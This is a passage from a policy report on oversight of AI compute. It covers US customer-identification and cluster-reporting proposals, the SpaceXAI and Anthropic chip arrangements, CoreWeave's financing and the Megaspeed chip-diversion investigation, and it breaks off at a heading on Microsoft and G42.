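Critics of KYC rules worry that they would let the government watch what people do in the cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* replies that providers would share customers' identities but not the content of their work, much as banks identify customers and flag suspicious activity. This answers the objection to identity checks but is less convincing for AI training, because the 2024 proposal would have required providers to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs. Detecting those runs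 would have required some attention to what customers were doing.

Commenters also asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian privacy laws. The Commerce Department replied that these laws either did not protect the information or had exemptions that would apply. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers and proposed that only employees who needed customer records could see them.

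The Department of Commerce estimated that the rules would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year for all affected firms combined. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resold cloud services. The low estimate assumed 25 affected providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The high estimate averages about $93,000 per firm.

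Both estimates assume that checking each new customer takes about 20 minutes and costs $39, and that each firm has between 100 and 1,000 new customers a year. The largest cloud companies probably have many more, so the department may have underestimated their costs even if its upper total is too high. The department could not calculate the financial benefits of preventing attacks.

The department proposed to limit the cost by letting each provider design checks suited to its own business and letting American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. A provider with strong measures against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though it would still have to report AI training. The department refused to exempt small firms as a group, because attackers could use them instead.

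These measures may not fully address Interconnected's concern that regulation strengthens the companies already large enough to afford it. It supported customer checks anyway, but said it had no good solution to this problem. It noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had both promoted these checks.

Another objection is that skilled attackers would pass the checks. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts to stay inside American networks for long periods. ITIF doubted that the proposed scheme would have stopped the group and warned that the scheme could divert staff and money from finding real attacks.

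This objection is stronger for hacking than for frontier AI. A hacker may need only one stolen account, whereas a developer training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips for months, under a contract the provider is likely to examine closely. The developer could still hide its ownership behind a shell company. Interconnected suggested automatically reporting any unknown customer who suddenly starts using AI chips.

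Cloud companies also questioned whether they could tell what their customers were training. The i2Coalition, a trade group for companies that build and run the internet, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would spare providers from inspecting private work, but it would also remove much of the independent check that makes them useful to a regulator, unless they compared the certifications with their own records of the chips and hours customers used.

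### Registering large clusters

In September 2024, BIS published a plan to carry out the part of Biden's order that dealt with developers and owners. According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2024), an American company would have to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in which links faster than 300 gigabits per second connect the machines directly or through one another.

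A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold if its speed is measured with 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. BIS did not specify which format to use.

A company with 60,000 H100s, roughly enough for a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days, could fall below the cluster threshold if its computing capacity is measured in 16-bit operations. The company would have to report such a run if it carried one out, but if it only rented the chips to others, it would not have to report the cluster. An owner might also avoid reporting by dividing a large cluster into smaller groups with slower links between them, though this would slow training somewhat.

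Companies would have reported every quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A report due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

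BIS intended to ask companies how they protected their training runs, who held their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and for the results of their safety tests. The draft list of questions did not mention a cluster's location or total computing power, although Biden's order required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was open-ended.

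The plan would have affected few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. The Commerce Department estimated that cloud companies would spend 245,229 hours setting up their customer-identification programmes. Registering the largest clusters would have taken much less work than checking every foreign cloud customer, and would have covered owners with no customers. But BIS would have relied on owners to report truthfully.

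BIS based the plan on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from American industry to support national defence. The law also permits inspections of company premises and records, though the draft rule did not provide for any. BIS had already used the law in January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies developing the most capable models.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect these reports, and BIS does not appear to have ever finalised the plan. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a future president could probably order similar reporting without a new law.

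### Who fell outside both proposals

The two proposals covered different companies. The table shows how their draft definitions would have applied to some common arrangements.

| Who runs the chips | Customer-identification proposal | Cluster-reporting proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company with foreign customers | Covered | Covered if a cluster exceeds the threshold |
| American cloud company with only American customers | Must confirm that they are American | Covered if a cluster exceeds the threshold |
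| American developer using its own chips | Not covered | Covered if a cluster or training run exceeds a threshold |
| Foreign company reselling American cloud capacity | Covered through its American supplier | Not covered; the supplier may have to report the cluster |
| Foreign cloud company with its own chips abroad | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developer or state project using its own chips abroad | Not covered | Not covered |

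Owner-operators fell outside the customer-identification proposal because they have no customers to identify. Colocation operators probably did too, since their tenants control the machines. The cluster-reporting plan would have covered the largest American owner-operators if BIS had finalised it. For example, xAI, with about 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centres, would have had to report at least one of the centres if the chips there formed a single cluster.

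The cluster-reporting plan left out companies incorporated abroad, even though Biden's order referred to companies and organisations in general. A foreign company could have bought 200,000 American chips, installed them in its own country and trained a frontier model without reporting to the US government under either proposal. Export controls could still have restricted the sale. To get regular reports after the chips arrived, BIS would have had to make them a condition of the export licence or reach an agreement with the host government.

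## xAI and other developers that own their chips

xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows what happens when no cloud company stands between a developer and its chips. Before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. It ran its own chips at two data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. No cloud provider kept records of its training runs there or could cut off its access to the chips. The business is now called SpaceXAI.

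Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that xAI's data center has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. It could reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. Heim, Fist and colleagues describe a run of 10^26 operations that would take 60,000 chips 90 days. At the efficiency they assumed, all of Colossus 2 could do the same work in about five days.

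Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed Colossus 2 second, behind the 1,037-megawatt Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The two rankings can differ because some chips do more computing per watt than others.

### SpaceXAI as a cloud provider

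SpaceXAI also rents chips to its competitors. In May 2026 it gave Anthropic access to Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic leased the entire site. The site mixes several generations of chip, which may have made it inefficient for training Grok.

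The arrangement soon grew to cover both Colossus sites. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The payments total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, Anthropic had signed further deals that brought the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

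Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, according to Moon's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (2026). *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and runs until June 2029. The AI developer Reflection AI is a third customer. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the resulting business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

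SpaceX's disclosures imply at least 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, and about 660,000 across Colossus 1 and 2. If the chips Google rents are at these two sites, Google and Anthropic rent about half of the total, not counting any chips Anthropic uses at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI can record how many chips these customers use and for how long, but it has no outside provider for Grok. SpaceX said in May that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

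SpaceXAI is also a doubtful check on Anthropic. As a rival, it has little reason to protect Anthropic, but it has a large financial reason to keep the contract. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion. Either company can end the deal after an initial period, but only with 90 days' notice, which is long enough to finish the 60,000-chip training run in Heim and colleagues' example. Musk has said he may eventually take the capacity back, but that would be a commercial decision rather than enforcement of any AI rule.

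### What outsiders can see

Colossus 2 is too large to hide from satellites. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in satellite images, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of hardware, and saw gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. By October the turbines looked connected. SpaceX's prospectus later described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts, which is consistent with the images. For June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, both close to the 946-megawatt estimate.

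Other sites may be harder to measure. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 900 megawatts could easily have 650 or 1,250 megawatts. Chip counts give better estimates but are harder to get, because outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish or are required to. Nvidia does not publish a full list of what each buyer receives. SpaceXAI announced a total for Colossus 1 when it leased the site to Anthropic, and SpaceX's prospectus gave figures for each cluster at Colossus 2.

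Power permits are also incomplete evidence. According to Willison, the gas turbines at Colossus 1 initially ran without US Clean Air Act permits because the company classified them as temporary. Anyone checking only permits would have missed part of the power supply. Satellite evidence can go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's timeline, computing capacity at Colossus 2 doubled between early April and mid-June 2026.

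None of this evidence shows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes AI coding software, as users of Colossus 2, but doesn't say how they divide its capacity. A satellite image also couldn't show when a training run starts, how long it lasts or which model it produces.

### Anthropic's leased chips

Anthropic is moving towards SpaceXAI's original arrangement, though it still rents most of its compute. Under its new programme, Anthropic Direct, it controls the chips in data centres built to its specifications. About a dozen of these data centres are under construction in North America, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that summarises a Financial Times report. One, in Louisiana, should provide about 245 megawatts from 2027, roughly a quarter of Colossus 2's present capacity.

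The chips are mainly TPUs, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* reports that Anthropic announced a purchase of one million TPUs directly from Broadcom. Anthropic's prospectus, however, describes leases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the leases will cost about $161.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

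Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* gives a figure of $125.2 billion, which is $36 billion lower. It may leave out an earlier deal of the same reported size, described in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, in which a separate finance company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.

Several companies share the roles that xAI once combined:

- Finance companies hold title to at least some of the chips. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund one such company with $63 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.
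- Developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining supply the data centres. Another, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic, as Macquarie (2026) announced.
- Fluidstack, a European neocloud, sets up and maintains the TPUs on site, according to ServerNews.
- Anthropic decides what to run on them.

Anthropic would probably count as the owner under Epoch AI's informal test, which is based on control rather than legal title. The finance companies could perhaps recover the chips after a default, but they have no obvious reason to watch for unsafe training. Broadcom has a strong reason to keep the arrangement going, because it may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion and could owe the lenders about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying for the chips in the October deal. Fluidstack and the site operators may have useful records of which machines are installed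 and working, but Anthropic is their direct customer, with no cloud provider in between.

The table shows the contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, using the amounts that Tom's Hardware collected. Some amounts are minimums and others are maximums, so the total is approximate.

| Supplier | Value | Does a cloud provider run the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | $161.2 billion | No |
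| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Yes |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Yes |
| Google and other TPU suppliers, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Unclear |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Unclear |

About 60 per cent of this spending goes to cloud providers and 20 per cent to the Broadcom leases. The remaining contracts could raise the share that Anthropic controls to about 40 per cent.

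Anthropic has commercial reasons for the change. Its prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, could put their own computing needs first and may "gain insight" into its business, as Forlini reports. Cloud providers are useful to a regulator because they know about their customers. That knowledge is also a commercial risk to Anthropic, so the company has a reason to leave them even if it has nothing to hide.

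OpenAI's plans are less definite. It is reportedly interested in investing in its own compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but owned very little of its hardware in September. Even data centres named after its Stargate project don't necessarily contain its own chips, since Oracle supplies some of that capacity.

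### Rules on developers

Governments may be able to regulate these owners without going through a cloud company. Frontier developers are few and well known, and a law can put duties on them wherever they get their chips. Such a law can also cover things a cloud provider ordinarily can't see, such as whether a developer tested its model properly. The EU, California and New York have taken this approach, and Illinois SB 315 also addresses developers directly.

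The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator see how much compute developers use. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task) poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also document the computing power, time and energy used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can demand the documents.

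These figures come from the developer and cover one model at a time. They don't list the developer's chips or its other training runs. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may fall outside it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly summarize for the state any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help a regulator learn about a concealed training run. It doesn't require developers to report how many chips they have or how much computing each model took.

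New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state will receive a continuous record of a developer's compute, or even the quarterly reports that the lapsed federal cluster-reporting plan would have required.

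SpaceXAI is so large that a regulator would hardly need to check whether it had enough chips to train a model above either threshold. The whole of Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about half a day. The regulator would have more trouble finding out how many such models the company had trained, and when.

### What an outside provider would add

Suppose SpaceXAI reported that a training run used 10^26 operations when it had used five times as many. If SpaceXAI had rented the chips, the cloud provider could multiply the number of chips by the hours used and notice the difference. Satellite images couldn't expose it, because Colossus 2 could perform nearly 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for either figure. Electricity bills might narrow the range, but SpaceXAI generates much of its power with its own turbines, so some of the power records would be its own.

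A regulator that wanted to stop a run would also have no one outside the company to ask. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer for refusing, but these powers don't give the Commission control of a data centre in Memphis. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that expects about $3.1 billion a month from one customer. A court could order SpaceXAI to stop a run, but the company's own staff would have to carry out the order.

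Developers' purchases of their own chips have so far reduced potential oversight more than actual oversight, because American cloud providers have no general duty to check domestic customers' training runs, and the largest contracts give them strong reasons not to interfere. Laws that apply directly to developers can reasonably cover safety testing and incident reports, which providers were never well placed to supervise, but they are a poor substitute for independent records of compute. A government could recover some of that independent evidence by requiring the largest chip owners to keep detailed logs and letting inspectors check the logs against the machines. For SpaceXAI, inspectors could start at two known sites around Memphis.

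## Specialised AI clouds: CoreWeave and Megaspeed

A specialised AI cloud, or neocloud, usually controls developers' access to its chips, so a law could give it the same duties as Amazon or Google. CoreWeave and Megaspeed are both neoclouds that run Nvidia chips. CoreWeave is a publicly traded American company that publishes detailed accounts. Megaspeed is a private company in Singapore, and US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China.

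### Borrowed money and leased buildings

Hyperscalers can pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Neoclouds have to raise money from outside, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. At CoreWeave, a customer first signs a multi-year contract. A subsidiary then borrows money to buy the chips, and the customer's payments help repay the loan. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

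CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators, describes one such loan. In March 2026, lenders agreed to lend a subsidiary up to $8.5 billion until 2032. The amount it can draw depends partly on the cost of the equipment and the income CoreWeave expects from it. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets, but with limited exceptions they can't pursue the parent company. The agreement also restricts the subsidiary's asset sales, which makes it harder to resell chips quietly and gives the lenders a reason to check that the chips are still there.

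By autumn 2026 CoreWeave's total debt was near $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Its interest bill for the quarter to September was $846 million, four times its operating income. Equipment manufacturers also supply it on credit, and customers increasingly pay in advance. Customers advanced $2.1 billion that quarter, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the next three months.

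CoreWeave rents many of its buildings, so a regulator could approach the landlords as well as the company. The leases usually run for five to 15 years. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had signed leases worth $40.7 billion that had not yet begun. It had also agreed to pay up to $19.6 billion over 16 years for one site with 525 megawatts of power. CoreWeave also depends on outside developers, and in 2025 delays by one of them led it to cut its planned capital spending for the year to between $12 billion and $14 billion, according to Alpha Spread (2025).

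### CoreWeave's fleet and customers

CoreWeave's data centres had more than 1.7 gigawatts of power in use at the end of September 2026, twice as much as at the start of the year, according to CoreWeave (2026). Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its computing power has grown in line with its electricity supply, it now has about 1.7 million. The true number could be higher because newer chips do more computing per watt, or lower because Epoch AI's estimate included chips that CoreWeave had not yet installed.

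CoreWeave had 51 active data centres and 1.5 gigawatts of power at the end of June, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. The average site had about 29 megawatts, enough for roughly 20,000 chips at the 1,470 watts per chip calculated from CoreWeave's 2024 figures. A customer that wanted 60,000 H100s for a frontier training run would need one of the larger sites or several average ones. If the run were split across sites, each site's landlord might see only part of it, but CoreWeave would have records of all of it.

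CoreWeave's accounts show that it had spent about $30 billion on technology equipment and unfinished projects by the end of 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips gives a cost of roughly $36,000 per H100-equivalent, including servers, networking and some construction.

A few customers pay for much of this capacity. CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 72 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. A year later the two largest supplied 45 and 20 per cent. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest share was 30 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. At Nebius, another neocloud, the largest customer supplied 33 per cent. CoreWeave's accounts identify these customers only by letter, and the same letter can refer to different companies in different periods. Investors can see how much CoreWeave depends on its largest customer,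 but a regulator would need other records to identify that customer.

CoreWeave has named some of its customers elsewhere. By August 2025, it had announced contracts worth $15.9 billion with OpenAI, according to its results on Equibles (2025), equal to about half of its $30.1 billion revenue backlog (the revenue it expects from contracts already signed). It has since expanded its business with OpenAI and with the AI developers Cohere and Perplexity. It also rents chips to hyperscalers, including Meta.

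CoreWeave's customers have reserved most of its capacity years ahead. Committed contracts brought in 98 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In August, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out". The backlog reached $132.5 billion by the end of September, about nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate. At the end of March, CoreWeave expected to earn about three-quarters of its contracted revenue within four years and the rest over the following three. A government that introduced new customer checks today would therefore have to apply them to existing contracts that run into the 2030s, or wait years for most of them to expire.

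CoreWeave already has a commercial reason to investigate its largest customers, because it borrows billions of dollars to serve them and needs to know whether they can pay. But a credit check may not show who ultimately controls a customer or what the customer intends to train. CoreWeave may know more about training than most providers do, because in 2025 it paid $1.0 billion for Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing and training AI models. Customers' contracts and the law would determine whether CoreWeave could use that software's records to check customers for a regulator.

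CoreWeave's debts make it harder for the company to act against a large customer. Its largest customer paid it about $1.1 billion in the September quarter, more than CoreWeave's interest bill. If CoreWeave closed that account and the chips stood idle, it could struggle to repay its loans. A customer that had paid in advance might also demand its money back.

In the current market, however, CoreWeave might not lose much by closing an account, because it could probably find new customers quickly, at least for chips in standard configurations. Intrator said in November that the company could sell all its capacity immediately but was holding some back. Rental prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter. If the shortage ended, CoreWeave would have more reason to keep a customer that broke the rules.

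### Why Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia

US export controls prevented Chinese AI developers from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS also barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review (2026), the rule did not expressly state whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented, for example in Malaysia.

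Cloud companies had reasons to think that export controls did not cover renting computing power to China. BIS had advised that supplying computing power was not an export. In 2025 it also withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule and said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited rentals to China. Companies widely treated these rentals as lawful. BIS now holds that its 2023 rule already covered some of them, and in November 2026 it introduced the remote-access rule.

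Southeast Asia grew quickly as a market for AI chips. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. These rankings are only indirect evidence of Chinese rental, since local businesses and American companies' regional data centres also need chips, and some chips were probably smuggled on to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took at least 300,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that many Chinese buyers still wanted the hardware itself, although National Law Review questions why anyone would smuggle chips when renting them appeared to be lawful.

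A201, a data centre planned in Malaysia, gives an idea of the size of these arrangements. It is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. The New York Times reported that it is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. At CoreWeave's average cost, that range of spending would buy between about 5,600 H100-equivalents (for $200 million) and 25,000 (for $900 million). Even 25,000 would be too few for the 60,000-chip training run in Heim and colleagues' example, but a developer could use either number to train smaller models or to serve models to the public.

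According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were also trying to reserve space in overseas data centres before the remote-access rule arrived.

### Megaspeed's chips and owners

Megaspeed grew rapidly in this market. It registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, which compiles press reports. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors.

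The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's finding that the company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which made Megaspeed the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. At CoreWeave's average cost, $4.8 billion would buy about 135,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is very rough because Megaspeed has not published how many chips it has or which models. But even half as many would be enough for the 60,000-chip run if they were all in one well-connected cluster.

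Megaspeed's business filings also show fast growth. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement lists less than $1 million in investing activities for 2024. There may be an ordinary explanation, since a company can acquire equipment on credit. CoreWeave does this, but it publishes the amounts, interest rates and repayment dates. Megaspeed's reported figures do not show who financed its chips.

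It is also unclear who controls the company. Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed and has the same office address and the same two listed officers. According to the filings, Alice Huang stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) calls her a former executive and controlling shareholder, although the filings name Swiftdata as the owner. Both could be true if she owned or controlled Swiftdata.

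Who controlled Megaspeed matters because US rules depended on where a buyer had its headquarters. If a company in China had been directing Megaspeed, US officials might have treated the purchases as unlawful even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

### What investigators suspect

According to Shilov, a 2025 New York Times investigation alleged that Megaspeed either let Chinese companies use its chips or re-exported them to China. Renting chips to Chinese companies might have been lawful at the time, but shipping controlled chips to China without a licence would not have been. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with US export controls.

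The investigation has taken more than two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators request Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company |
| October 2025 | Singapore police say they are investigating possible breaches of local law |
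| 12 November 2026 | Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to count its chips |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice Departments confirm their investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List |

The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. Neither department had disclosed charges against Megaspeed when they confirmed the case, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

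The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive items covered by American export controls. BIS will normally refuse licences for Megaspeed. In listing the seven companies, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. The listing followed criticism of the Commerce Department's delay, and that criticism grew after press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

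Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix sent AI chips out of the country. Speedmatrix leases data-centre space in Malaysia and can import AI chips without a permit. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia, and the trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. If Speedmatrix has exported such chips since then, it has therefore broken Malaysian law. An earlier shipment would not have needed this permit, though American controls could still have forbidden it.

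Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. His statement does not establish that every chip is still there, and the ministry was still examining the question with customs officials. Megaspeed's inventory could help answer it if investigators can compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, but they would need customer contracts and access logs to find out who had used the chips.

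Singapore is also still investigating Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had earlier investigated Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for further prosecution, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). A separate Singapore case, over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, has led to charges against five people and six companies, none of which is Megaspeed.

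### Size, jurisdiction, secrecy and legal duty

Megaspeed was large enough to afford customer checks. The Commerce Department's highest cost estimate for its 2024 identity rules averaged about $93,000 a year per firm, or 0.03 per cent of Megaspeed's revenue that year. A smaller neocloud might find that harder to afford and would probably depend more heavily on one customer. But CoreWeave also depends on its largest customers, despite having about six times as many chips as Megaspeed might have bought by the end of 2025. The number of neoclouds may matter more to regulators than their size, because supervising dozens of companies takes more staff than supervising five.

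Secrecy about ownership caused more trouble in Megaspeed's case. A provider can check its customers carefully and still be useless to a regulator if it secretly works for one of them. Nvidia was well placed to ask who owned Megaspeed, since it sold or indirectly supplied the chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned whether Nvidia asked thoroughly enough. Shilov reported in October 2025 that Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, four months after putting the company on its "no sell" list. Nvidia may have stopped sales as a precaution, because investigators had just asked for its records. According to The Standard, Nvidia has since said it will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its chip-tracking technology. Tracking would not identify Megaspeed's owners or customers, however.

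But even a neocloud with well-known owners could have rented thousands of chips to a Chinese developer without telling any government. Before November 2026, no American rule clearly required Megaspeed to refuse or even report such a customer, and CoreWeave had no general duty to verify its customers. This lack of a clear legal duty was the most basic weakness, and it affected hyperscalers too, as Amazon's rental to Shenzhen University shows.

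If Congress or BIS creates such a duty, the government's ability to enforce it will depend on jurisdiction. An American court can order CoreWeave to produce its records or close an account, and CoreWeave has offices, lenders and shareholders in the United States. Its growing foreign business could complicate enforcement. CoreWeave has contracted for more than 1.3 gigawatts outside the United States, over a quarter of its total, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would not have covered any foreign subsidiaries that ran those sites.

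American officials need more help from Singapore and Malaysia to supervise Megaspeed. They inspected the company alongside Singaporean law enforcement, but Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can act when a company breaks Singaporean law, for example by committing fraud. Malaysia did not restrict the re-export of AI chips until July 2025. An agreement with either government to require customer records and allow inspections would cover every neocloud in that country, including those that buy chips through intermediaries.

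Without such agreements, the United States' main leverage over a foreign neocloud is the company's need for more American chips. The Entity List should make it difficult for Megaspeed to buy new chips and spare parts, but it does not disconnect the chips already in its data centres. The remote-access rule now restricts how Megaspeed can rent those chips to Chinese companies. But BIS has already cut off Megaspeed's supplies, so it can no longer threaten to do so if the company breaks that rule. BIS could still offer to remove Megaspeed from the list in return for full access to its records, and the Justice Department could bring charges if it finds evidence of a crime.

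## State-backed buyers in the Gulf and Europe

The large state-backed buyers in the Gulf have known owners, unlike Megaspeed, whose ownership is still unclear after an American investigation of more than two years. Abu Dhabi backs G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The United States reached agreements with both governments before it approved large chip sales to either company. The United States' control over the chips depends on the terms of those approvals and on its willingness to enforce them.

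### Microsoft's agreement with G42

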